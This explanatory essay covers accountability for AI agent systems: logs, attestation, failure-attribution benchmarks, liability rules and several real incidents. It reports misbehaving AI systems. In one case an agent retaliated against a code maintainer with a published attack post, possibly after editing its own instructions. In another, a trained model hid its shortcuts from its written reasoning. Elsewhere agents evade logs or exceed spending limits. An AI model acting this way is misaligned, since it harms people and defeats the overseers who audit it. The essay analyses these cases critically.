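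PunkGo also shows how an intact log can be incomplete or wrong. An agent runs commands outside the trusted program and then reports the results. The program checks the format of each report but not whether the output it refers to exists, so the log could preserve a false report. By default, the log also leaves out actions that the program refuses. In another of Zhang's tests, an agent made 15 permitted attempts and 5 forbidden ones, and only the permitted ones appeared in the log. Zhang presents this as a deliberate trade-off, but an investigator looking for early signs of a hijacked agent would probably want a record of the forbidden attempts.

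### Checking the software that keeps the log

Attestation addresses the risk that the agency might have modified its logging program to write 700 whenever it received 200. In the strongest form, protected hardware signs a description of the running software and its configuration. A separate verifier compares the description with known good versions and issues a result, which the operator attaches to the record. The airline could then check that the agency's record came from the standard program.

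The IETF draft also lets an operator vouch for its own software with a signature, so "attested" can indicate strong or weak evidence. If no evidence is available, the record can note its absence, which may interest an auditor.

Attestation makes it harder to skip entries, because an auditor can know that the program running at the time would have recorded every request it handled. But the agency could still send a request through another machine that doesn't run the program. To catch that, someone has to compare the agency's log with the airline's, which would show a request for 700 euros whether or not the agency recorded it.

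### Is this practical?

Nian and colleagues tested the recording part with Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. Aegis allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, then writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. One call in a hundred was delayed by more than 23.1 milliseconds, which is still very little compared with the 1 to 30 seconds the researchers give for a model's response. A person reviewing a held call would take far longer.

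Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in the test, which included prompt injections and attempts to steal data. But these attacks were hand-picked, and attackers don't restrict themselves to a published list. Even if the 48 had been a random sample, a system with a perfect score could still miss about 6% of attacks. Aegis wrongly stopped or held six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, an agent that makes a thousand calls a day would trigger about twelve false alarms, and its operator might be tempted to loosen the rules.

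Blocking attacks is a different job from supporting a later investigation. Aegis records the agent that made a call and its session, but not the full chain of agents before it. In the flight case, its log at the agency would show the request for 700 euros but might not connect it to the assistant's 200. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a complete audit of any deployed system. Recording may be fast, but these tests don't show that the records would settle a dispute.

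Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, to show that most agent software isn't ready for audits. They found 617 security problems and classed 269 as critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. They use the count as a proxy for audit readiness, arguing that a system with basic security holes is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This argument has some merit, since an attacker who can run commands may also be able to alter the log. But the projects could fix all 617 problems and still have no field in their logs for approvals.

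Only 134 of the findings, about 22%, were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, it produced 680 findings and automatically dismissed 615 of them as likely false positives. Of the remaining 65, 31 were confirmed. The error rate won't be the same for a program with a different design, but raw totals from this kind of scanner are clearly not very informative until someone has sorted through the findings. The six projects were all open source, so they don't show what commercial operators record internally. Nian and colleagues also built the scanner, Aegis and the recovery method themselves, which they list as a limitation.

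### When the logs are missing

Even a good log can be unavailable when somebody needs it. Agents' output gets copied into emails and reports without the data about who produced it, and no single company holds the whole trail in a chain like the traveller's. Nian and colleagues propose that developers publish an "Auditability Card" that answers six questions about their system, one for each of the five conditions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. Their sample answer to the sixth question for Aegis is that it has no built-in recovery and depends on external evidence.

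For text, a method called implicit execution tracing is a partial substitute. As an agent writes, the method slightly shifts the probabilities of its word choices in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Each agent has its own pattern, like a watermark. An auditor with the keys later slides a window along the text, scores each stretch against the patterns and looks for points where the author changes.

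In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent and recovered the order of the contributions fairly well. In a test that removed all agent identifiers, it scored only 21.5–24.5% on attribution to agents, against 0–4.2% for the comparison methods. Picking an agent at random would be right 17–25% of the time. The comparison methods scored far below that, so the measure probably requires more than naming the right agent, but a score under 25% is still a weak basis for blaming a company.

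The method also requires every agent in the chain to embed its pattern while it writes, and someone has to keep the keys. Companies that couldn't agree to share logs would have to agree on this instead. The work includes no test against an opponent who tries to remove the pattern. The method also identifies only who wrote a passage, not what the agents did or in which direction they passed messages. In the traveller's case, it might identify the agent that wrote "your cheap flight is confirmed" above a business-class ticket, but it could not show whether the agency had ever received the 200-euro limit.

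## Can investigators find the cause of a failure from the logs?

Suppose the traveller obtains complete, signed logs from all three companies. They show that her assistant sent a limit of 200 euros and that the agency's agent then asked the airline for any fare up to 700. She now knows what happened, but perhaps not why. The agency's agent could have misread the request, obeyed an instruction planted in a reseller's message, or raised the limit after the airline turned down a cheaper request. To show that one of these caused the business-class ticket, she would need to know that the booking would have gone differently without it, and the logs record only the booking that was made.

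Failure attribution means working out from a log which agent and which step caused a failure. Most research on it aims to help developers repair their systems. Developers can tolerate many wrong answers because a repair at the wrong step usually fails and they can try another, but someone deciding who owes a refund can't check an answer this way.

### Naming the agent and the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems into a test called Who&When. In each log, annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They judged this by reading the logs separately, then discussed their disagreements.

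In one case, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12 that had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. A second agent left the film out when it compared the two lists at step 16, and counted five films instead of six. The decisive error was therefore at step 16, though the failure became visible only when the wrong total came out at step 19.

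The best automated method in 2025 identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. Newer models are much better at finding the step, even without a special method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several commercial models by asking them for the failing step. The best found it in 52.4% of Who&When's shorter logs, which average nine steps, and 39.3% of its longer ones, which average 29.

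*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) correctly identified the agent responsible for the failure in 72.3% of all 184 logs, and the step in 52.7%. The method first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects before choosing which agent and step to blame.

Scores are higher still on a newer test. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen step and injected an error there. This produced 12,326 failed runs whose causes they knew without asking annotators. On text runs from this set, Deng and colleagues correctly identified the agent that caused the failure in 85.4% of 89 runs and the step that caused it in 80.3% of 300 runs.

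Most of that improvement comes from the change of test rather than the method. When Deng and colleagues gave one model the whole log and asked it to identify the step that caused the failure, it scored 17.9% on Who&When and 69.7% on the newer set. The runs in the newer set are much shorter, and their injected errors may stand out more than natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes the single-agent runs from its tests because scores on them are close to the maximum.

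The cause of a failure is still hard to find when the failure arose naturally in a long run. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 such failures, with a median of 48 further steps after the original error. In one, an agent planning a trip mistook a nightly room price for the total price of a two-night stay. A later check corrected the food budget but not the room price. The best method identified the exact step in 24.1% of cases and the responsible role in 51.1%. Always guessing the most common role for each kind of task would have identified the role in 40.3%. All the methods in this comparison used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a stronger model might do better.

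| Test | Kind of error | Average steps per run | Best agent score | Best exact-step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 result | Natural | 22.2 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, with DeFA | Natural | 22.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text runs, with DeFA | Injected | 7.5 (full set) | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | Natural | 156.3 | 51.1% | 24.1% |

(The tests divide runs into steps differently, so the lengths are only roughly comparable.)

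These methods are accurate enough to show a developer where to look first. But even at 72.3% accuracy, a method blames the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases, and the agents in a dispute may belong to different companies.

### Disputed labels

A low score can also mean that the answer key is wrong. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. They found three reasons, and some cases had more than one:

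- In nine cases the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own fatal error.
- In five, two agents had failed together. For example, a supervising agent told a browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.
- In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step.

GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. The reviewers' judgement is also open to dispute, but the original annotators reported being uncertain about 15–30% of their labels. Annotators disagree more about long runs. When two annotators labelled the same run for *LongRCA Bench*, they chose the same step in 40.3% of cases and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%.

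Investigators can read the same log and still disagree about the cause of a failure because they use different rules for assigning fault. Suppose the agency has a second agent that checks every order but misses the changed limit. Under the Who&When definition, the agent that changed the limit is at fault, because its error is the earliest one whose correction would have saved the booking. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule. When a later agent had the job of catching a mistake, it attributes the failure to the step where that agent missed it, which here puts the checking agent at fault. If another company runs the checking agent, the choice of rule decides which company gets the blame.

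A label that names one agent and one step can therefore hide a choice that somebody ought to justify. For a refund, an investigator would do better to list every error that mattered and say who had the duty to prevent or catch each one. Whether anyone is legally liable is a separate question.

### Rerunning the failure

Ma and colleagues test hypotheses about what caused a failure. Their software keeps everything before the suspected step, changes an instruction or plan there, and lets the agents continue. If the task then succeeds, that supports the hypothesis. The changes turned 18% of the failures into successes in one set of tasks and 28% in another. The tests confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the hypotheses and left the rest unresolved.

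They also found that several different changes could each have made the same failed run succeed. A successful repair therefore shows that one party could have prevented the failure, but other parties may have been able to prevent it too. The traveller would probably have refused a 640-euro fare if the airline had asked her to confirm it, but that doesn't make the airline responsible for the agency's altered limit.

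Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested whether the steps labelled as the cause of a failure had really caused it. They took 47 failed runs by a coding agent, restarted the agent many times from different points in each run, and measured how often it went on to succeed. If a labelled step caused the failure, the chance of success should drop at that step. It didn't drop at 66% of the steps labelled by four AI judges. A human annotator did only a little better, with no drop at five of the ten steps tested. The two newest judges also found a "mistake" in eight of ten successful runs.

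The step where a run went wrong often looked ordinary. In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and settled on the wrong part of the program. It succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from before the search and in none from after it. In 30 of the 47 failures, no single step accounted for half of the drop in the success rate, so those failures had no one decisive step.

These measurements apply to particular agents with a limited number of steps left, and a more capable agent might have recovered. The method also needs about 331 restarts for each failure, and even then it located the largest drop exactly in only 28% of simulated repetitions. It was better at finding the point after which the agent had almost no chance of success.

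### A number for each party's contribution

When several parties contributed, an investigator might want to measure how much each one did. Hu and colleagues define the causal contribution of a party p as:

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋p]

Here ω is the harm, τ is the sequence of events that took place, and τ₋p is the same sequence with party p's relevant decisions removed or neutralised. The formula gives the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if those decisions were removed or neutralised.

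The traveller's booking happened only once, so the probabilities would have to come from reruns or a model. Suppose investigators could rerun it 100 times under each of four conditions, with these invented results:

| Condition | Runs that end in a business-class ticket | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 90 | |
| The agency's agent passes on the 200-euro limit | 5 | Agency: 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 |
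| The airline's agent asks the traveller to confirm business class | 30 | Airline: 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Another assistant sends the same correct limit | 90 | Assistant's operator: 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.45 because either the agency or the airline could have prevented most of the bad bookings. They are therefore not percentages of a refund.

The airline's 0.60 also depends on what counts as neutralising its decision. If investigators replace its agent with one that obeys the authority it receives, the result stays at 90 and the airline's contribution falls to zero. Before anyone can calculate the airline's contribution, someone has to decide whether the airline should have asked.

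Hu and colleagues hold a party responsible only if it contributed to the harm and could have foreseen it, judged by what a reasonably informed party in its position would have expected. The airline received permission to sell any class for up to 700 euros, so it could argue it had no reason to expect a complaint. Any responsibility not assigned to the parties goes to institutions, such as standards bodies or certifiers, if they could have closed the gap. The formula makes each party's share proportional to its contribution but doesn't set how much should be left for institutions.

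It fails badly when either of two errors alone would have caused the problem. Suppose economy is sold out and the agency's agent raises the limit to 700 euros in any class. Separately, a bug makes the airline's ticketing system ignore limits.

| Agency's error | Airline's error | Probability of a business-class ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 1 |
| Removed | Present | 1 |
| Present | Removed | 1 |
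| Removed | Removed | 0 |

Removing only the agency's error would not have prevented the harm, so the agency's contribution is 1 − 1 = 0. The airline's contribution is also 0 for the same reason, even though removing both errors would have prevented the harm. Hu and colleagues include a condition meant to stop parties from hiding behind complexity, but it protects the victim only when a party's contribution is above zero. In this case, all the responsibility would pass to institutions.

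A standard remedy from game theory is the Shapley value, which measures how much each error raises the probability of harm when the errors are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order. If the agency's error is added first, it raises the probability from 0 to 1 and the airline's error adds nothing. The reverse is true if the airline's error is added first, so each party's average is 0.5.

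*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents software that estimates Shapley values for the steps of an agent's run. Its validation used only artificial examples. Ten errors can occur in more than 3.6 million orders, so in practice an investigator would have to work from a sample of them. The equal split between the agency and the airline comes from the averaging rule, not from evidence that they were equally careless.

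Hu and colleagues call their measure a "theoretical anchor" and don't claim that anyone can observe it directly. Their experiments show that software can recognise likely failures while an agent is still running, which is useful for stopping it in time. In one example, a badly aimed search query signals a 51% risk of failure, and they assign part of the responsibility to the developer of the search skill. But a query that predicts a failure may not have caused it. A confusing task could produce both, in which case a better search skill might not have helped.

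### What an agent writes about its reasons

The agency's log may include the reasoning its agent wrote before it acted. For example, the agent might have written that economy was full and the customer needed to travel, so it would raise the limit. That may not be why it raised the limit, because written reasoning is another output of the model, and training can change what a model writes about its behaviour more than it changes the behaviour.

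*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google reports that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but this didn't mean that the model took fewer. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

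An agency that rents a model usually can't check how the developer trained it. If its agent chose the business-class fare without mentioning commission, the omission is weak evidence that commission played no part. Google's figures cover only omissions, so they don't show how often models invent reasons. The agent's stated motive may well be true, and investigators could test it by rerunning the choice with the commission removed to see whether the agent still raises the limit.

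Asking the agent to review its own log is not a good substitute. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment that showed models identical wrong claims, sometimes as their own thoughts and sometimes as messages from a user or a tool. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims was 23 to 93 percentage points higher when the claims seemed to come from a user or a tool.

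An outside AI judge's written answers may also leave out information present in its internal activity. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models as they read failure logs. For one model, the classifier found the failing step in 47.6% of the shorter logs, while the model's written answers found it in at most 14.3%. But the classifier had learned from labelled failures, so not all of the gap is information the model could have included in its answers.

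### Which records help

Investigators are better at finding the cause of a failure when they can see the inputs an agent received. Chen and colleagues collected full records of 220 failures, then hid parts of them from an AI investigator. The records included all the inputs each agent received at each step, as well as metadata on the original task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the system's design and code.

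| Records available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs, inputs and metadata | 66% | 30% |
| All of these, plus a system that can be rerun | 67% | 33% |

Inputs helped more than metadata, and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate gains. If the agency's log recorded only outputs, it would show a request for 700 euros but not whether its agent had ever seen the figure 200. Chen and colleagues estimate that the logs in at least 21% of the original Who&When cases also contained too little for a reliable answer. Being able to rerun the system helped identify the correct step in only about seven more of the 220 cases. The experiment hid all the metadata at once, so it doesn't show how much a record of the software version would help by itself.

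Ordinary monitoring data can be almost useless for finding the cause of a failure. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 216 faulty runs in which an agent chose the wrong record early on and later steps acted on it correctly. They gave five AI models different versions of each log. When the log contained only fields that fit OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring software, the models detected nearly every failure but found the original error at most 0.5% of the time. With full records, they found it 33.8% to 97.2% of the time, depending on the model.

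The content of the agent's decision mattered most. When Zhu and Pu hid which record the agent had selected, every model's score for finding the faulty step fell to zero. Hiding the data that linked the selection to an actual record also sharply lowered some models' scores. The runs were artificial and all had the same kind of delayed error, so the exact scores may not carry over to real systems. But an agency that logs only the time and status of each call could easily know that a booking went wrong without being able to find out where.

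Zhu and Pu also built pairs of runs with different causes but identical visible logs, so the only correct answer was that nobody could tell. Two of the five models still named a culprit every time, even when told to check that the evidence supported a single answer. If the traveller's lawyer asks such a model who was at fault, it may give a confident answer that the logs don't support.

Reruns need still more detail, because the cause may be the state an agent inherited from an earlier job. An investigator who restored only the messages would miss it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a coding test in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from a clean project and 36.5% when they inherited earlier changes.

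Even a saved copy of the whole system can be incomplete. In a test where tools failed at random, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved states and compared the resulting runs with the original run. At a 5% failure rate, 9 of 24 restored runs diverged from the original, and at 20%, 20 of 24 did. The restored runs all agreed with one another, so comparing them only with each other would have hidden the fault. The saved state had left out the position of the random-number generator, and adding it removed the differences. The final result in this test was the same despite the differences, but a different sequence of tool failures could matter in a real dispute.

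The test didn't include a language model. A model that a company rents over the internet may answer identical requests differently, so investigators may have to compare many reruns instead of reproducing the original exactly. For the flight, the agency would need to have saved the price list, the available seats, the messages its agent received and the version of the model it was using, because the seats and prices will have changed by the time the traveller complains.

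## When an agent's operator is known, is anyone held to account?

Suppose the logs are complete and investigators agree that the booking agency's agent raised the traveller's limit from 200 euros to 700. The traveller knows the agency's name and address, but the agency can still ignore her emails.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning a person or body the actor must answer to, such as a court or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum doesn't have to punish anyone, but if consequences aren't possible, the actor is only supplying information. Openness alone isn't enough for accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine what the actor discloses. The paper is about European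 public bodies, but its definition also fits companies.

| Part of the relationship | What records can supply in the flight case | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| An actor | The company behind the agency's agent | A rule that the company answers for its agent |
| Explanation | The limit the agent received and the limit it sent | A duty to hand over the log and explain it |
| Questions | Details to check the agency's answers against | A forum that will hear a dispute over one plane ticket |
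| Judgement | Evidence of what happened | A standard for what the agency should have done |
| Consequences | The size of the loss | Power to order a refund, and money to pay it |

Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, argues in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) that traceability requires establishing how a system was created and for what purpose, as well as how it worked. An action log doesn't cover all of this. In the traveller's case, the explanation would include why the agency let its agent raise a customer's limit at all. Someone probably made that decision months before her booking, so it won't be in the booking's log, but a court would need to know the reasons for it to judge whether the agency was careless.

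A forum can also know exactly what went wrong and still blame nobody in particular. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) describes the Ariane 5 rocket that destroyed itself shortly after launch in 1996, with direct losses of about $370 million. The software crashed because a number was too large for the format it was being converted to. The backup had already crashed for the same reason, and the rocket veered off course. Investigators established all this but spread responsibility over programmers, designers, testers and managers, and nobody held any person or team directly responsible. Kroll doesn't count this as a complete failure of accountability, since the European Space Agency was clearly responsible as an organisation and the inquiry led to significant changes in engineering practice.

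### Strict liability without the log

Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Strict liability is a good test of this claim. It makes an operator pay for the harm its agent causes even if the operator took every reasonable precaution, just as a tiger's keeper traditionally pays if the tiger escapes and bites someone. The victim has to prove the harm and connect it to the operator's agent, but doesn't have to find the faulty step or show that anyone was careless.

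*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* separates who is to blame from who must compensate the victim, and argues that the two questions require different information and that neither answer follows from the other. Strict liability settles who must compensate the victim and can leave blame undecided. That could be useful if *Governing AI Agents* is right that monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents whose decisions are fast, numerous and impossible to interpret.

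In 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. He kept a screenshot of the answer. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him, but in 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites the case as an example of software promising a price that its operator didn't want to offer.

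The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care, so the airline was liable for negligence rather than strictly liable. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only answered questions, not an agent that buys tickets itself. But the tribunal was able to hold a known operator to account using Moffatt's screenshot and the airline's own website, without finding out why the software gave the wrong answer.

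The claim by Nian and colleagues is therefore false if "auditability" means meeting their five conditions, which include a full record of the agent's actions and their context, because a forum can sometimes make an operator pay without any of the operator's logs. If "auditability" means any trustworthy evidence, the claim is nearly trivial, since even under strict liability the victim has to show whose agent it was.

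For a chain of agents, the law also has to specify who pays first. Bovens observes that forums often hold a large organisation to account as a whole, without working out which official did what. A law could likewise require whichever company took the traveller's money for the flight to refund her. That company could then try to recover the money from the others, which have the logs and the lawyers to argue about what caused the failure.

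Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, so operators would have one less reason to keep vague logs. Logs would still help them defend themselves against false claims. But careful operators would have to pay for accidents they couldn't have prevented, and some may charge more or withdraw their agents. A compromise would be to presume an operator at fault if it couldn't produce adequate records.

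### Operators who cannot pay

Liability deters careless operators only if they expect to pay. In a simple model, an operator's expected payment is

expected payment = t × s × min(H, A)

where t is the chance that someone traces the harm to the operator, s is the chance that a claim then succeeds, H is the harm and A is the operator's assets. The operator can't pay more than it has, so the formula uses whichever of H and A is smaller. Suppose an agent causes harm of 100,000 euros.

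| Chance of tracing | Chance that a claim succeeds | Money available | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20,000 | 3,000 |
| 90% | 30% | 20,000 | 5,400 |
| 50% | 30% | 100,000 | 15,000 |
| 90% | 30% | 100,000 | 27,000 |
| 90% | 90% | 20,000 | 16,200 |
| 90% | 90% | 100,000 | 81,000 |

Raising the chance of tracing from 50% to 90% adds only 2,400 euros to the expected payment of an operator who has 20,000 euros. Even if tracing were certain, that operator would expect to pay only 6,000 euros. An operator with enough money to cover the harm would expect to pay 15,000 euros with the chance of tracing still at 50%.

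A 10,000-euro safeguard that was certain to prevent the harm would be well worth buying for society, but an operator that expects to pay 5,400 euros would save money by going without it. Larger damages wouldn't change this, because even if a court awarded a million euros, the claimant could still collect only 20,000.

Good records may also help claims succeed, which the model leaves out. If they doubled the chance of success from 30% to 60%, the expected payment in the second row would rise to 10,800, just enough to make the safeguard worth buying. A person for whom 20,000 euros is everything she owns may also be more careful than the expected payment suggests. The owners of a company created to run one risky agent have less to lose, because they can usually close it and keep their other assets.

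The last two rows show what might happen if strict liability raised the chance of a successful claim to 90%. The expected payment would triple, but the operator's assets would still limit it. Compulsory insurance or a bond could remove that limit and get the victim paid. But insurance deters carelessness only if careful operators pay lower premiums, and an insurer might need operators' logs to tell which ones are careful. Insurance also does nothing about operators who hide and never buy it.

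### What happened when phone companies signed calls

Caller authentication for US telephone calls is one of the largest tests so far of whether identifying actors reduces harm. Scammers often fake the number that appears on a phone's screen. Congress passed a law against this in 2019, and large phone companies had to use a system called STIR/SHAKEN on the internet-based parts of their networks by the end of June 2021. It works in three steps:

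1. The caller's phone company signs a short message containing the number the call comes from, the number it is going to and the time.
2. It adds a grade. An A means that it knows the customer and that the customer may use the number, a B means that it knows only the customer, and a C means only that it knows where the call entered its network.
3. The receiving company checks the signature and can use the result when it decides whether to label or block the call.

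The signature therefore identifies a phone company that vouches for the call, not the person making it. To find the caller, an industry group asks each company in the chain which company or customer it got the call from. A genuine signature can shorten the search because it identifies the company that signed.

A call can lose its signature when it crosses older equipment. TransNexus, which sells authentication software and monitors calls, found that only about 40% of calls in 2024 still had a signature when they reached the receiving phone company. It also regularly found signatures on unwanted calls, sometimes with an A grade. A scammer can rent real numbers, and a phone company can give an A without checking properly.

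Both made little difference to the total number of automated calls. YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion in 2021 and about 53 billion in 2024, though this includes wanted calls such as appointment reminders. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, received more than 3.4 million complaints about automated calls in the 2021 fiscal year and 1.1 million in 2024. Better blocking, stricter enforcement and people giving up on complaining could all have contributed to the fall in complaints, so these figures can't show how much the signatures helped.

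The clearest success came from cutting callers off. In July 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, ordered them to stop carrying calls from a group selling car warranties, and later reported that these calls had fallen by 99%. Regulators already knew the two men who ran the group, and both were under lifetime bans from telemarketing, but the group still made more than five billion calls in three months of 2021. The FCC fined the group almost $300 million in 2023, but such fines are hard to collect. The Wall Street Journal found in 2019 that the FCC had collected $6,790 of the $208 million in robocall fines it had imposed since 2015.

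In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The caller ID showed someone else's number, but Lingo Telecom had signed the calls with an A, the rating that certifies a caller's right to use the number shown. Investigators traced the calls to Lingo and its customer, Life Corporation, in about two weeks, but the role of Steve Kramer, the political consultant who had ordered them, became public after a magician told NBC News that Kramer had paid him to make the recording. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo paid $1 million in a settlement. A jury acquitted Kramer of the state criminal charges in 2025.

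The records were enough to identify the companies even though the caller's number was false, but a witness identified the man. Lingo was also much easier to penalise than an unknown caller, because it needed other phone companies to accept its calls. The FCC used this dependence in August 2025, when it removed more than 1,200 phone companies from a register, so other companies had to refuse their calls.

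Most agents similarly depend on companies such as model providers, web hosts and payment services. Arbel and colleagues call the link between an agent and a human "thin identity" and compare it to the rules that require banks to know who their customers are. Experience with phone calls suggests this link would achieve more if the companies that agents depend on also had to check their customers and cut off those that cause harm.

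### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib. In February 2026 he rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project required contributions to come from people. The agent researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the incident to 11 February and lists the operator and the model as unknown.

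Shambaugh used public records to reconstruct the agent's activity on GitHub, the website where it submitted code. He reports in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that it worked day and night for 59 hours and published its post about him roughly eight hours in. He considers this good evidence that it was acting autonomously, but GitHub's records couldn't show whether the operator had told it to attack him.

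The operator later came forward anonymously and described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. According to The Shamblog, the agent ran on the open-source assistant OpenClaw, with its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator denied ordering or reading the post and said a typical instruction was "you respond, dont ask me".

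The agent's personality came from a file that included the instruction "Don't stand down" and described the agent as a "scientific programming God". The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the "Don't stand down" line had appeared. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. He couldn't be much more certain without the agent's internal records.

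*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) argues that tracing an OpenClaw agent requires records of what it read from memory as well as its tool calls. Shambaugh could have answered most of his questions from a dated history of MJ Rathbun's personality file and the operator's messages, if he could have trusted those records. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. Shambaugh had asked the operator to shut the agent down and had asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record.

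By Bovens's definition, the operator gave an explanation but was not held accountable. The operator chose when to speak and what to disclose, and did not explain why they had left the agent running for six days after the attack. Readers could condemn the operator, but this had little effect because they didn't know the operator's name.

A second incident in the same affair ended differently. The news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article containing AI-generated quotes that Shambaugh never said. It retracted the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. The reporter's byline did more for accountability than 59 hours of GitHub timestamps. Shambaugh regards the outcome as the system working, because the more than 1,300 people who commented on the site's statement knew whom to be unhappy with.

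It may have been possible to find MJ Rathbun's operator. Shambaugh had some clues about the person's location and background but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. GitHub, the hosting company and the model providers probably had email addresses or payment details, which a court might have ordered them to disclose. The operator could stay anonymous as long as nobody forced these companies to help. Even with a name, Shambaugh would have had to decide whether it was worth the cost to sue someone whose assets he didn't know.

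An operator who runs an open model on a personal computer can avoid some of these companies. No model provider then has a customer account, a payment record or a copy of the agent's requests, and the operator can switch off any local log. The remaining records belong to the services the agent visits. An agent that stays on its own machine may leave none, but one that attacks a stranger has to publish or send something somewhere. Shambaugh wants rules on agent identification and operator liability, and a duty for platforms to enforce them. A platform could require an agent to have a verified owner before it posts, but an operator willing to lie might register the agent as a human.

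### The person who clicked "approve"

A known operator can still shift the blame to an employee. A court could see from an agency's log that Maria approved the business-class ticket at 15:05. The log may not record that she had only a few seconds to look at it, or that her screen didn't show the customer's limit.

Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies people and automation, calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, this person absorbs the blame for a system's failure. Kroll, citing her work, observes that people often blame accidents in autonomous systems on "human error" even when the human had little meaningful control. In his lecture *A Path towards Trustworthy and Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he adds that automation makes each supervisor responsible for more output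 but leaves supervisors with less experience of the work.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how blame can be split between a company and its safety driver. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car's data showed it had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Video from inside the car showed that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down. Federal investigators named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

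Vasquez deserved some of the blame, since her job was to watch the road and she wasn't doing it. But Uber had designed a system that relied on one person staying alert through hours in which little happened. The records captured her few seconds of inattention far more vividly than the company's decisions over the previous months. A log of approvals for an agent's actions could have the same bias, because it records every click an employee makes but usually not who designed the approval process.

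This matters especially for software companies. Azarang describes workplaces where agents write most of the code, humans decide whether to release it, and the development platform's routine records are the only evidence of what happened. These records can show who approved a change, but to judge whether that person should have approved it, a reviewer needs to know what test results and warnings they had at the time.

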